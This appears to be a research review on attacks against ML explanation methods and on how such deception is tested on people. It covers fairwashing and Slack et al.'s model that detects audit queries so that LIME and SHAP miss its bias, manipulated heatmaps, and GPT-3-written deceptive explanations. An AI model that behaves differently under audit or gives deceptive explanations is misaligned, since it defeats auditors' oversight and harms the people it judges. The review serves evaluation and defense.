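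### Deceiving an auditor who runs the explanation method

The auditor's position is stronger still if they can query the model and run LIME or SHAP themselves, because the owner then cannot edit the explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that the owner can still deceive the auditor by building a model that fools these methods.

In one attack on LIME and SHAP, the model has a biased part for real people's data and a harmless part for the altered copies of that data on which LIME and SHAP base their explanations. A classifier inside the model predicts which kind of input the model has received.

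Slack and colleagues made the bias as extreme as possible by having the biased part use only race or gender. The harmless part used one decoy feature instead. They tested on COMPAS (6,172 criminal defendants), Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants), holding out a tenth of each dataset for this purpose.

| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
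|---|---|---|---|
| Race or gender lost first place in LIME | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Race or gender lost first place in SHAP | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| Same decision as the biased model (version built for LIME) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same decision as the biased model (version built for SHAP) | 91% | 75% | 80% |

The attack on LIME worked almost perfectly, and every real person in the test still got the biased decision. Hiding the bias from SHAP meant giving up some of the biased decisions. On Communities and Crime, a quarter of the decisions no longer matched the biased model. With ε = 0.05, the version built for LIME is ε-agreeing on all three test sets and the version built for SHAP on none. A table with only the first two rows would not show this difference.

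SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless part used two decoy features. The attack then removed race from first place in only 67 per cent of cases on COMPAS and 71 per cent on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the rule that SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. This rule tends to spread the scores over several features when no single feature explains the result.

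The owner also has to guess which method the auditor will use. Models built to fool LIME did not work against SHAP, while models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Smaller differences mattered less, and the attack still worked when LIME's settings or the number of background examples in SHAP changed. An evaluation should state whether the attacker knows the exact explanation method or only its type, and test what happens if the attacker guesses wrong.

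An auditor could also test for bias without an explanation method, by submitting pairs of realistic applications that differ only in the suspected feature. Le Merrer and Trédan describe how campaigners traditionally test a club's bouncer in the same way, by sending people who differ only in that feature. Slack and colleagues' model should classify both as real applications and give its biased decisions, which would expose it. Their result is strong evidence against relying on LIME or SHAP alone, but it doesn't show that an owner can escape every audit.

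### Tuning an attack to the wrong model

An outsider, by contrast, may know the explanation method but not the model. Researchers often suggest that such an attacker could practise on a similar model and hope the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one.

Noppel tested this by training three small image networks with the same architecture on the same images, with a backdoor in each. The attack added a trigger to an image to force a chosen prediction, and slightly changed the other pixels to make the explanation look like a square. He tuned the pixel changes to one network, then showed the images to the other two.

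| Average distance from the square (lower is better for the attacker) | Gradient maps | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger only | 0.291 | 0.283 |
| With pixel changes, on the network they were tuned to | 0.112 | 0.073 |
| With pixel changes, on the other two networks | 0.280 | 0.278 |

On the other networks, the pixel changes kept only about 6 per cent of the improvement for gradient maps and 2 per cent for Grad-CAM. The trigger still forced the chosen prediction at least 99.8 per cent of the time, but this is less surprising because every network had learned the same trigger during training.

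This attack required knowing the exact weights, not just the architecture and the training images. If Noppel had reported only the results on the first network and written that the attacker "knows the model", a reader might have assumed that a close copy would work.

The experiment used small networks and tuned the pixel changes to one network at a time. An attacker who tuned them to several at once might do better. The attacker's aim may matter too. Pesce and Wei's attack needs no weights, but it is designed only to change the explanation, not to produce a particular one. Aïvodji and colleagues' fairwashed explanations did transfer, perhaps because a list of rules depends on a model's decisions rather than its exact slopes.

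### What the explanation discloses

In their 2026 review of 25 privacy studies, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday separate the attacker's knowledge of the model from what the service discloses, because an explanation can reveal a lot by itself. In one of the studies, attackers copied a network that recognises handwritten digits. They needed 1,000 queries to reach 95 per cent accuracy when the service returned only predicted labels, but 10 when it also returned a gradient for each query. Both attacks would count as black-box because the weights stayed secret.

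Of the 25 studies, 13 try to copy a model, nine try to find out who was in the training data, and four try to reconstruct private information about a person, with one study doing two of these. The risk varies widely. One study used the distance between a person and their counterfactual to guess whether they were in the training data. On one credit dataset, this method identified 5.13 per cent of the training records while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of other records. In several tests on two other datasets, it did little better than chance.

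Reconstruction can be exact if the model is simple. In a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score of a feature is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose each 1,000 of debt adds 0.02 to the risk score and the average debt is 10,000. If debt has a SHAP score of 0.60, the applicant owes 40,000, which is 30,000 more than average. Anyone who knows the weight and the average can work out the debt from the explanation, even if the applicant was never in the training data.

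Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday found five ways in which attackers get an explanation:

- The service returns it in response to the attacker's own query.
- The attacker works it out from predictions, which is possible even if the service gives no explanations.
- The attacker obtains a report written for someone else, for instance through a leak.
- The attacker has privileged access, such as a developer's.
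- The owner has published a simplified version of the whole model.

Attackers who manipulate explanations also need some way to see how the explanations change. For example, an attacker who tunes an image until its heatmap looks right needs either the model or repeated access to its explanations. A service that shows explanations only to its own staff would block an outsider who doesn't have the model.

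According to the review, papers should also name the caller who sends the query, the person whose data it concerns, and the adversary. For attacks on explanations, the reader of the explanation belongs on this list too. "User" could mean almost any of these people. When a broker submits an altered application, the broker is both caller and adversary, the data belong to the applicant, and the reader is a loan officer. When a lender fairwashes a rejection, the lender is the adversary and runs the model, and the applicant is the reader.

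The review also recommends running the same attack without the explanation, keeping everything else fixed. In one study that used explanations to identify training data, a version of the attack without explanations also beat older attacks by a wide margin, so part of the improvement came from the attack's other components.

### How often do real attackers have this access?

The reviews by Noppel and Wressnegger, Baniecki and Biecek, and Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday record what access researchers assume attackers have. None of them measures how often real attackers have that access, so the evidence about real attacks is indirect.

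Noppel's thesis lists 23 entries for attacks that change only the input. All of them target explanation methods that use the model's internals, such as gradient maps, and only four also target model-agnostic methods. His list of fairwashing attacks has seven entries, six of which target model-agnostic methods. Research on outsiders has therefore concentrated on explanations that require access to the model's internals, which outsiders are least likely to have. However, Baniecki and Biecek note that some later attacks need no access to the model.

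Outsiders can sometimes get explanations from real services. One of the privacy studies tested its attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and reconstructed private data from the Shapley values they returned. In *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues found that some published systems that provide explanations to analysts and developers also expose those explanations to adversaries. Neither finding shows that outsiders can obtain weights or gradients, or that anyone outside research has used access to explanations for an attack.

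Noppel suggests that an attacker could get deeper access by selling a manipulated model online, breaking into a company to replace its model, or tampering with the hardware that records the images. These routes are plausible, but an attacker who can do these things could often cause harm more directly. An evaluation that assumes such access should explain why the attacker would bother to manipulate the explanation. With Noppel's backdoors, the attacker has a good reason, because they hide a changed prediction from people who use explanations to look for attacks.

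Access is much less of a problem for owners, who control the model and often the explanation too. Whether they would use that access to deceive people is an open question. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a study that found the explanations of advertisements given by Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button to be incomplete and potentially misleading. This is evidence that a real company gave poor explanations, but not that it meant to deceive. Aïvodji and colleagues likewise present the fairness audit in their 2019 paper as a hypothetical scenario.

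## How do the reader's expertise and the purpose of the explanation decide which attacks are realistic?

To judge whether an attack is realistic, we need to know who reads the explanation and what they do with it. An attacker with all the access they need can still fail if the person reading the output notices that something is wrong, and changing an explanation that nobody uses achieves nothing.

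*Adversarial Attacks in Explainable Machine Learning* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2025) gives the most detailed framework for deciding which attacks are realistic, given the reader's expertise and the purpose of the explanation. It is the journal version of a 2021 preprint and adds worked examples on real images.

### When the reader sees only the prediction

Vadillo and colleagues start with three labels for the same input x. The model's prediction is f(x), the label a human reader would choose is h(x), and the true class is y. Suppose x is a chest X-ray of a patient with Covid-19, and both the model and a radiologist must choose between "normal", "Covid-19" and "other pneumonia". There are four ways in which the labels can agree or disagree:

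| Condition | Model | Radiologist | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = h(x) = y | Covid-19 | Covid-19 | both |
| f(x) ≠ h(x) = y | normal | Covid-19 | only the radiologist |
| h(x) ≠ f(x) = y | Covid-19 | other pneumonia | only the model |
| f(x) ≠ y and h(x) ≠ y | other pneumonia | other pneumonia | neither |

The radiologist and the model can both be wrong and still disagree. The radiologist might choose "other pneumonia" while the model predicts "normal". The radiologist would then correctly reject the prediction, but for the wrong reason.

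An ordinary adversarial example takes an input that both the model and a radiologist classify correctly and changes it so that only the model gets it wrong. This does little damage if the radiologist sees the prediction, disagrees and overrules it. It is dangerous if nobody can overrule the model in time, or if the radiologist trusts the model more than their own judgement.

Vadillo and colleagues point out that an attacker could also start from an input that the model gets right and the radiologist gets wrong, and alter it so that the model makes the same mistake. They call this human error confirmation. The radiologist has no reason to look again because the model's output matches their own opinion.

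This attack is harder to target than an ordinary one because the attacker has to know or guess which mistake the radiologist will make. Suppose a radiologist sees 100 X-rays of patients with Covid-19 and mistakes 20 of them for other pneumonia. If the attacker makes the model predict "other pneumonia" for all 100, the predictions will confirm those 20 mistakes but contradict the radiologist on the other 80 X-rays, which would soon look suspicious.

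The damage is also less clear than it seems, because the radiologist made the 20 mistakes without any help and the attack only removes the chance of correcting them. If the model would normally have been right about all 20 and changed the radiologist's mind about half, the attack leads to ten more wrong diagnoses, plus one for each of the 80 correct diagnoses that the radiologist abandons.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found that pathology experts followed an AI's estimate more closely when it resembled their own mistaken estimate.

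### Adding the explanation

When the model explains its classification, the reader can also compare the model's explanation, g(f, x), with the reasons they would give themselves, g(h, x). To limit the number of cases, Vadillo and colleagues now assume that the reader would classify the input correctly and for good reasons.

They compare explanations by whether the model's explanation agrees with the reader's, written g(f, x) ≈ g(h, x), and by whether it supports a particular class, written g(f, x) ∼ y for the true class or g(f, x) ∼ f(x) for the predicted one. An explanation can support the right class without agreeing with the reader's, for example if it points to a minor sign of a disease and leaves out the main one.

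Vadillo and colleagues illustrate the cases with a Covid-19 patient's X-ray. The model is COVID-Net, which has an accuracy of 92.6 per cent, and the explanation is a Grad-CAM heatmap. In the table, ≉ means that two explanations disagree, and ≁ means that an explanation does not support a class.

| Case | Condition | Prediction | Heatmap | What the radiologist might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
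| A.1 | f(x) = y, g(f, x) ≉ g(h, x) | Covid-19 | anything the radiologist would not have pointed to | the model is unreliable |
| A.1.1 | as A.1, but g(f, x) ∼ y | Covid-19 | only the right half of the original heatmap | the disease affects only one side |
| A.2.1 | f(x) ≠ y, g(f, x) ≉ g(h, x), g(f, x) ∼ f(x) | normal | both lungs, roughly evenly | the model checked both lungs and found nothing |
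| A.2.2 | f(x) ≠ y, g(f, x) ≉ g(h, x), g(f, x) ≁ f(x), g(f, x) ≁ y | normal | areas outside the lungs | the output makes no sense |
| A.3 | f(x) ≠ y, g(f, x) ≈ g(h, x), g(f, x) ∼ y | normal | the original heatmap | the model looked in the right place |

Cases A.2.1 and A.2.2 both belong to a wider case, A.2, in which the prediction and the explanation are both wrong.

A.1.1 is easy to underestimate because the diagnosis is still correct. But if the heatmap covers only half of the affected area, the radiologist may misjudge how far the disease has spread and choose the wrong treatment.

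A.2.1 shows that the same heatmap can be convincing for one prediction and useless for another. Even highlighting across both lungs fits a prediction of "normal", because it suggests that the model analysed the whole area and detected no problem. With a prediction of "Covid-19", it would not show the radiologist where the disease is.

In A.3, the explanation supports the true class, so a reader may notice that it doesn't fit the prediction. The attacker can avoid this by finding an ambiguous explanation, which supports both classes. A heatmap can fit either answer, like the unsigned scores on the loan form. For example, a radiologist could read a bright patch next to the word "normal" as an area that the model examined and cleared.

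Vadillo and colleagues also ran an ordinary attack that forced the prediction "normal" without controlling the heatmap. The heatmap moved to mostly irrelevant areas, which might have revealed the attack. This won't happen with every image, but it shows why an attacker might need to control both the prediction and the heatmap.

These images illustrate each case but don't measure how often such attacks work. Vadillo and colleagues say they have no expertise in chest X-rays, and the dataset doesn't mark the areas a correct heatmap should highlight, so they assumed the original heatmap was reasonable. Two doctors assessed the attacks and validated the claims about them, which helps, but a test with radiologists who didn't know about the attack would provide much stronger evidence.

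The cases resemble the three types of attack defined by Noppel and Wressnegger. A.1 corresponds to a prediction-preserving attack, A.2 to a dual attack and A.3 to an explanation-preserving attack. However, Noppel and Wressnegger compare the explanation after the attack with the one before it, while Vadillo and colleagues compare it with the reader's own reasons. The two comparisons give the same answer only if the model's original explanation matched the reader's reasons. Often it doesn't, and an attack could then preserve a strange explanation and still leave the radiologist suspicious.

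### Eight settings

Vadillo and colleagues then describe eight settings and list the attacks that remain plausible in each. They don't always specify both a reader and a purpose, so some entries in the middle columns are inferred from their examples.

| Setting | Who reads the explanation | What it is for | Plausible attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: nobody can correct the decision or control its effects in time, as with driverless cars or mass content filtering | nobody, until it is too late | no practical use during operation | any that changes the prediction |
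| S2: development and testing of any model | developer | finding faults and checking the model's reasoning | A.1.1, A.2, A.3 |
| S3: the model's decision outweighs an expert's, as in credit risk or predicting reoffending | expert with little power to overrule it | understanding the decision | A.1.1, A.2, A.3 |
| S4: the reader has no expertise, for example because a bank keeps its criteria secret | customer or other novice | learning the reason for a decision | any |
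| S5: the reader has medium expertise, as in a difficult diagnosis | professional who wants support | clarifying or supporting a judgement | A.1.1, A.2.1, A.3 |
| S6: the reader knows some parts of the task but not others, as when sorting animals into groups and species | partial expert | filling gaps in the reader's knowledge | A.1.1, A.2.1, A.3, if the output fits what the reader knows |
| S7: the reader has high expertise, but the input may be ambiguous | expert | checking the model's answer | A.1.1, A.3, by means of ambiguity |
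| S8: the reason matters more than the prediction, as in machine maintenance, diagnosis or loans | whoever acts on the reason | choosing a repair, a treatment or a change to an application | A.1, A.2.1 |

Vadillo and colleagues' 2021 preprint swaps the labels S6 and S7, so "S6" in a paper may mean either partial or high expertise.

In S1, nobody can intervene because the prediction takes effect before anyone can read the explanation. For example, a content filter may block a million posts a day, far too many for moderators to check every heatmap. The attacker therefore gains nothing by making the explanation convincing or keeping it intact. An evaluation for this setting should concentrate on attacks that change the prediction.

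S3 is different because someone has time to read the explanation. An expert might notice a problem but be unable to overrule the model, or might have to justify any disagreement with it. A convincing explanation then helps the attacker because it gives the expert less to object to.

**Any attack can mislead a novice.** A novice has no reliable h(x) or g(h, x) to compare with the output. Someone who has never studied malware can't tell whether a program is dangerous, or which parts of its code indicate danger. The attacker can change the prediction, the explanation or both, and the novice has little chance of noticing. Vadillo and colleagues conclude that models for such readers need the most protection.

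Almost any attack could fool a complete novice, but few readers are complete novices. Someone who can't read an X-ray still knows that a lung disease should be in the lungs, so a heatmap that highlights the patient's shoulder might puzzle them. A novice can also notice when an output contradicts itself. If a bank rejects a loan and gives a high income as the reason, the applicant can question the decision without knowing anything about credit scoring.

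Readers with medium or partial expertise can check some things but not others. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of someone who can't diagnose skin cancer but knows that dark spots are important. To fool this reader, an attacker has to keep the heatmap on the dark spots, or at least make it fit the predicted class. Someone with partial expertise may recognise a reptile but not its species. An attacker could get this person to accept the wrong species of lizard, given a suitable explanation, but not a parrot.

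An attacker can fool an expert only with an ambiguous input, one for which more than one answer, or more than one reason, is defensible. An expert has a good idea of both the right answer and the right reasons, so no explanation should convince them of an answer they can't defend.

Vadillo and colleagues look for such inputs in ImageNet, reasoning that most people are experts at recognising everyday objects. One photograph contains both a curly-coated retriever and a suit. After the attack, the model predicts "suit" and highlights the suit. This counts as a mistake because the ImageNet label is the dog, but a viewer could reasonably accept it. In another version, the model highlights the dog but calls it an Irish water spaniel, a breed that looks very similar.

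The second version also shows that expertise can be narrow, because someone who easily recognises a dog may not know its breed. Vadillo and colleagues use this in another attack, which keeps the original heatmap for a photograph of a Great Pyrenees but changes the predicted class to a kuvasz, a white wolf or a Labrador.

Other kinds of explanation can be ambiguous too. Vadillo and colleagues made a model with prototype explanations classify a Labrador as a Doberman. They chose prototypes from training images labelled "Doberman" that also contained a dog like the one in the input, so the resemblance came from that dog rather than the Doberman.

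### One altered heatmap, four readers

The same attack can be harmless for one reader and serious for another. Pesce and Wei, who present a prediction-preserving attack on heatmaps, write that such attacks could be even more dangerous than ordinary adversarial examples in some scenarios. The framework helps identify those scenarios.

Suppose a driverless car recognises a stop sign and brakes. If an attacker changes only the heatmap, the car will still brake, because nothing in the car acts on the heatmap. An attacker who wants to cause an accident would have to change the prediction. The heatmap could matter later if engineers use it to investigate a crash, but its reader would then be a developer.

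**A loan applicant.** A loan form has no heatmap, but an attacker could change a list of scores in the same way. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know how the bank makes decisions (S4) and needs the reason for the rejection to improve the application (S8). Vadillo and colleagues describe an applicant who is rejected because of a low salary but told it is because they are too young.

This deception is realistic, but a lender probably wouldn't carry it out through a carefully chosen change to the input, since it can edit the scores directly. The applicant can check a few facts, such as whether they have the debt that the explanation mentions. An evaluation that measures only how far the scores moved doesn't account for what the applicant can check, and a false reason that they can't check may need only a small change to the scores.

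A radiologist would probably distrust a heatmap that had moved to the corner of the image, even though larger changes score as stronger attacks under Pesce and Wei's measure. A smaller change that keeps one affected area and hides another is more likely to go unnoticed and more likely to affect treatment.

The attack is therefore realistic if it produces case A.1.1, and much less so if it produces an obviously wrong heatmap. Researchers would need to check whether the new heatmap is medically plausible. How the radiologist uses the heatmap also matters. A missing patch may change nothing if they have already made a diagnosis and only want to confirm that the model works, but it could be serious if they use the heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy.

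Suppose a network correctly identifies pneumonia, but only because it has learned to recognise a marker that one hospital prints on its X-rays. A developer could discover this from heatmaps that highlight the marker. An attacker who moves the highlighted area to the lungs would hide the fault, and the hospital might then use a model that fails on other hospitals' images.

However, a developer usually looks at many heatmaps, so changing one would achieve little. The attacker would have to alter most of the images the developer examines, or manipulate the model so that it produces misleading heatmaps even for unaltered images. Developers can also test the model in other ways, such as covering the marker and checking whether the prediction changes. The attack is realistic only if it survives the checks the developer would normally run.

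### How well does the framework hold up?

Vadillo and colleagues acknowledge that expertise is difficult to quantify. This affects their main claim about experts, that a user with high expertise will notice wrong outputs "by definition". If being an expert means noticing errors, no experiment could show an expert failing to notice one. The claim also fits badly with human error confirmation, an attack that requires the expert to be wrong. That attack isn't listed for any of the eight settings.

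Expertise seems to depend on the task as well as the person. Vadillo and colleagues list complex medical diagnosis under medium expertise, although the readers are doctors, and everyday photographs under high expertise, although the viewers have no special training. The same radiologist could have high expertise on a clear X-ray and medium expertise on a difficult one.

Researchers could measure expertise by how often a reader is right about the same kind of input without the model's help. If radiologists correctly classify 98 per cent of one set of X-rays and 70 per cent of another, an evaluation could report results for the two sets separately. Researchers could then test the claim about experts by checking whether readers accept wrong outputs on the easier set only when the image or explanation is ambiguous.

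#### Do experts notice wrong outputs?

Vadillo and colleagues based their conclusions about experts on reasoning, not experiments. Studies of doctors using AI offer some indirect evidence, although the doctors were given wrong advice rather than manipulated explanations.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a result that fits the framework well. It measured automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, among readers of brain scans. False alarms from the AI reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3 to 23.3 per cent. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 per cent as unremarkable with or without the AI. Only nine readers took part, so the lack of any change among the most experienced could be partly luck.

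The results for mammograms were less reassuring. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong.

A defender of the framework could fairly answer that mammograms are ambiguous, because the radiologists had to choose a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images, and neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart. But the framework is less reassuring if a routine task for specialists counts as ambiguous, because attackers who can succeed "only through ambiguity" would still have many opportunities.

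The time a reader has also affects which attacks are realistic. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that pathology experts relied more on AI advice when they had to work quickly, and that those with more professional experience relied on it less. When wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, time pressure made the resulting error larger, but it didn't make such reversals more frequent. S1 is therefore the far end of a scale. An expert with ten seconds per image has some chance to intervene, but less than one with ten minutes, so an evaluation should state how long the reader has.

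*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* provides evidence for considering the explanation's purpose. It tested doctors training in breast imaging. In 19.4 per cent of the cases in which they chose the right BI-RADS category despite wrong AI advice, they still changed the patient's management to follow that advice. A researcher who recorded only the category would have counted the doctors as unaffected in these cases.

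#### Combining settings that overlap

Vadillo and colleagues say that a task can belong to several of their settings. This overlap is unavoidable because the settings describe different things. S1 and S3 concern the reader's power to intervene, S2 and S8 concern the purpose of the explanation, and S4 to S7 concern the reader's expertise. For example, a loan applicant can be a novice who needs the reason more than the prediction and has no power to change the decision.

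The framework does not include a rule for combining the lists of attacks, but its logic suggests that a realistic attack must both escape the reader's notice and change something the reader uses. Suppose a maintenance engineer with medium expertise already knows that a pump will fail and wants to know why. S5 allows A.1.1, A.2.1 and A.3, while S8 allows A.1 and A.2.1. Only A.1.1 and A.2.1 satisfy both, since A.1.1 is a kind of A.1. A.3 is excluded because it leaves the explanation correct, and the engineer needs only the explanation.

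An A.3 attack should stay on the list when the reader uses both the prediction and the explanation. For example, a radiologist who relies on the prediction as well as the heatmap could still send a sick patient home after such an attack. If nobody can intervene, S1 takes priority and expertise no longer matters.

With this rule, the overlap is not a serious flaw. Evaluators could skip the S-numbers and directly answer how well the reader can judge the input, what the reader will use the output for, and whether the reader can act on any doubts in time. The numbers are still useful as examples.

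#### The reader can change their mind

A more basic limitation is that the framework has only one human label, h(x), so it doesn't separate what the reader thinks before seeing the model's output from what they decide afterwards. It therefore leaves out the most important step in an attack on a person, which is the change in their decision. If a radiologist starts with the right diagnosis and the model gives a wrong one, the harm depends on whether the radiologist switches.

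Rosenbacke (2025) makes this distinction in a separate framework for errors made by doctors working with AI. In a "false conflict" error, a doctor who was right follows wrong advice. In a "true conflict" error, a doctor who was wrong ignores correct advice. In a "false confirmation" error, wrong advice supports a doctor's wrong judgement. Vadillo and colleagues' human error confirmation attack would cause this last error deliberately.

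We can add this step to the original notation by writing h′(x) for the reader's final decision:

| Before the reader sees the output | Final decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) ≠ h(x) = y | h′(x) = y | the reader resists the attack |
| f(x) ≠ h(x) = y | h′(x) = f(x) | false conflict: the attack succeeds |
| h(x) ≠ f(x) = y | h′(x) = h(x) | true conflict: the reader ignores good advice |
| f(x) = h(x) ≠ y | h′(x) = h(x) | false confirmation: the mistake stands |

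True conflict matters for attacks on explanations even though the model's prediction is right. Suppose the model correctly predicts Covid-19 while the radiologist suspects another kind of pneumonia. An attacker who makes the heatmap look absurd could persuade the radiologist to ignore the prediction, causing a wrong diagnosis without changing the prediction. Vadillo and colleagues don't cover this attack in their cases with explanations, because they assume that the reader would have been right.

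False confirmation may be especially hard to correct. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues report that in Rosenbacke's study of ear infections, almost no doctor revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI had agreed with it. Such false confirmations made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study, though the AI didn't necessarily cause them, since the doctors were already wrong.

In the *When AI Persuades* experiment, people were most vulnerable to persuasive explanations of wrong answers on hard tasks, as Vadillo and colleagues' framework would predict. Younger people and those who already trusted AI were also more vulnerable, but the framework does not include age or trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that automation bias seems to vary with the interface and with whether people are accountable for their decisions. Two radiologists with the same skill may therefore react differently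 to the same attack.

#### The model's real reasons

The framework also has no symbol for what the model relies on, which matters most for attacks that hide a fault. The network discussed earlier recognises pneumonia from a hospital's printed marker. After the attack, its prediction is correct and the heatmap highlights the lungs, as a radiologist would expect. So f(x) = y and g(f, x) ≈ g(h, x), which is the condition for a normal output.

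Vadillo and colleagues place hiding bias, or fairwashing, under A.1.1, but the definition of A.1.1 requires the explanation to conflict with the reader's view. The most successful fairwashing gives the reasons that the reader hopes to see. For example, a lender who discriminates by postcode would want the explanation shown to an auditor to cite income and debt.

An evaluation can fix this by also comparing the explanation with the model's real behaviour. It could use the tests mentioned earlier, such as covering the marker on the X-rays or submitting pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. Agreement with the reader shows only that an explanation is convincing, so these tests are needed to check whether it is true.

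#### Attackers who want the reader to notice

The lists of plausible attacks mostly assume that the attacker wants the reader to believe the output, but Vadillo and colleagues also say that A.1, A.2 and A.2.2 could reduce trust in a model. For example, a competitor who wanted a hospital to abandon a good diagnostic tool could make it show absurd heatmaps next to correct diagnoses. Experts would be the best targets because they would notice the problem at once.

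For such an attacker, the advice about expertise is reversed. An obviously wrong explanation is not a realistic way to deceive a radiologist, but it is a realistic way to make the radiologist stop using the model. Researchers should therefore state whether the attacker wants the explanation to be believed before they count a reader's suspicion as a failure of the attack.

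## How should deception be tested on people?

Most researchers judge whether an altered explanation deceives people by measuring the explanation rather than testing it on people. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), for example, an attack on a photograph of a ship made two models' explanations highlight the wheelhouse as well as the front of the hull. The paper infers that such inconsistency causes confusion and mistrust. That may be true of someone who compares the maps from before and after the attack, but a real reader would see only the second map and might find nothing odd in it, because a wheelhouse is a good reason to call something a ship.

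Researchers can test deception directly by showing people the manipulated explanation and recording what they do. They then compare this behaviour with that of similar people who saw an honest explanation or none.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three ways of evaluating explanations:

- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A formula stands in for the quality of the explanation.
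- Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict what the model will do.
- Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and their real task, or a shortened version of it. Doctors might diagnose patients with the model's help.

Most attack research is on the first level, including the work of Ghorbani and colleagues, Pesce and Wei, and Babadi and Karimipour. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this level suits formulas that human experiments have already validated, methods that are still immature, and cases where experiments on people would be unethical. The first attack on a new explanation method can reasonably be considered immature. But a percentage change in scores is a valid proxy for deception only if someone has shown that larger changes deceive more people.

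Ethics limits the third level too. Nobody should show a doctor a false explanation for a patient who is waiting for treatment, so a realistic test has to use past cases with known answers.

### Experiments with manipulated explanations

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested fairwashing on law students. They first asked 47 students which features a model should use to decide whether a defendant is too risky for bail. The students most often chose race and gender as features to leave out, and earlier jail terms and missed court dates as features to include. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and left out earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

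In the main test, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, each of which matched at least 97 per cent of the model's decisions. They had to say whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the desired features | 10% |
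| Explanation with none of these features | 70% |
| Explanation with only the desired features | 88% |

Each row represents only about ten students. If seven out of ten people say yes, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. The effect of hiding race and gender is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the gap between 70 and 88 per cent. The students answered a question about trust but did not decide any bail cases, so the study falls between the second and third levels.

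Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, showed crowdworkers film reviews that a model had labelled positive or negative, with the supporting words highlighted. Some labels were deliberately false, and for these the highlighted words were the ones that best supported the false label. Each person saw 25 reviews and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the label was correct. Schneider and colleagues recruited 200 people and dropped those who rushed or always gave the same answer, which left 140 people and 3,500 answers.

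Average agreement was 3.74 for true labels and 3.58 for false ones. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but tiny, considering that participants could read the reviews themselves. The highlighting may have fooled them. But the sample kept anyone who spent at least five seconds per question, so many participants may instead have skimmed the reviews and agreed with whatever label they saw. The study had no comparison group that saw the labels without highlighting, which could have settled this.

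*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) included a group that saw an AI system's verdict without an explanation. In the study, 1,192 people rated how true 20 news headlines or trivia statements were, before and after the system gave its verdict. The other participants also saw an explanation written by the language model GPT-3, and about half of these explanations were deceptive. For false headlines, a false verdict alone raised belief by 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. The explanation therefore accounted for about a third of the total effect, but without the verdict-only group it would have appeared to account for all of it.

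Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, came closest to testing a prediction-preserving attack on people. Their participants predicted incomes or reoffending, or judged whether a text was biased or toxic. Everyone working on a task saw the same AI predictions, along with SHAP, LIME or manipulated scores. Li and Yin chose the manipulated scores to push people towards decisions that disadvantaged one group, such as women or Black defendants. These scores still had to support the AI's prediction overall.

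With 59 to 92 participants in each group, the manipulation made decisions significantly less fair on three of the four tasks. On the income and reoffending tasks, it widened the gap in false positives between the two groups of people being judged, and on the task about biased texts, it widened the gap in false negatives.

Participants rated the manipulated scores as no less useful or transparent than the honest ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't detect the manipulation. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the ratings, and someone can notice an odd score and still find the explanation useful.

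The threat model of *When AI Persuades* concerns people who accept wrong answers, but the experiment measured how much participants said they trusted each answer, from 1 to 7. The 205 participants each saw 10 right answers with valid explanations and 30 wrong ones with persuasive explanations. When participants said they had relied on the explanation, average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, it was 5.76 and 4.47. The experiment had no group that saw the answers without explanations, so we can't tell how much people would have trusted the wrong answers anyway.

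#### Tests with clinicians

The participants in these studies were students and members of the public, while attack papers often warn that doctors could be deceived. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test closer to a real task. Clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then with the AI's dose, and then with an explanation as well. In ten cases, the researchers had shuffled the explanation's scores among the features without telling the clinicians. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations fit a rare but plausible patient.

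The secrecy makes this a good model for other studies. However, the study shuffled the scores at random, while an attacker would choose scores that look convincing. The clinicians had also chosen a dose twice before seeing the faulty explanation, which may have made them less likely to change the dose.

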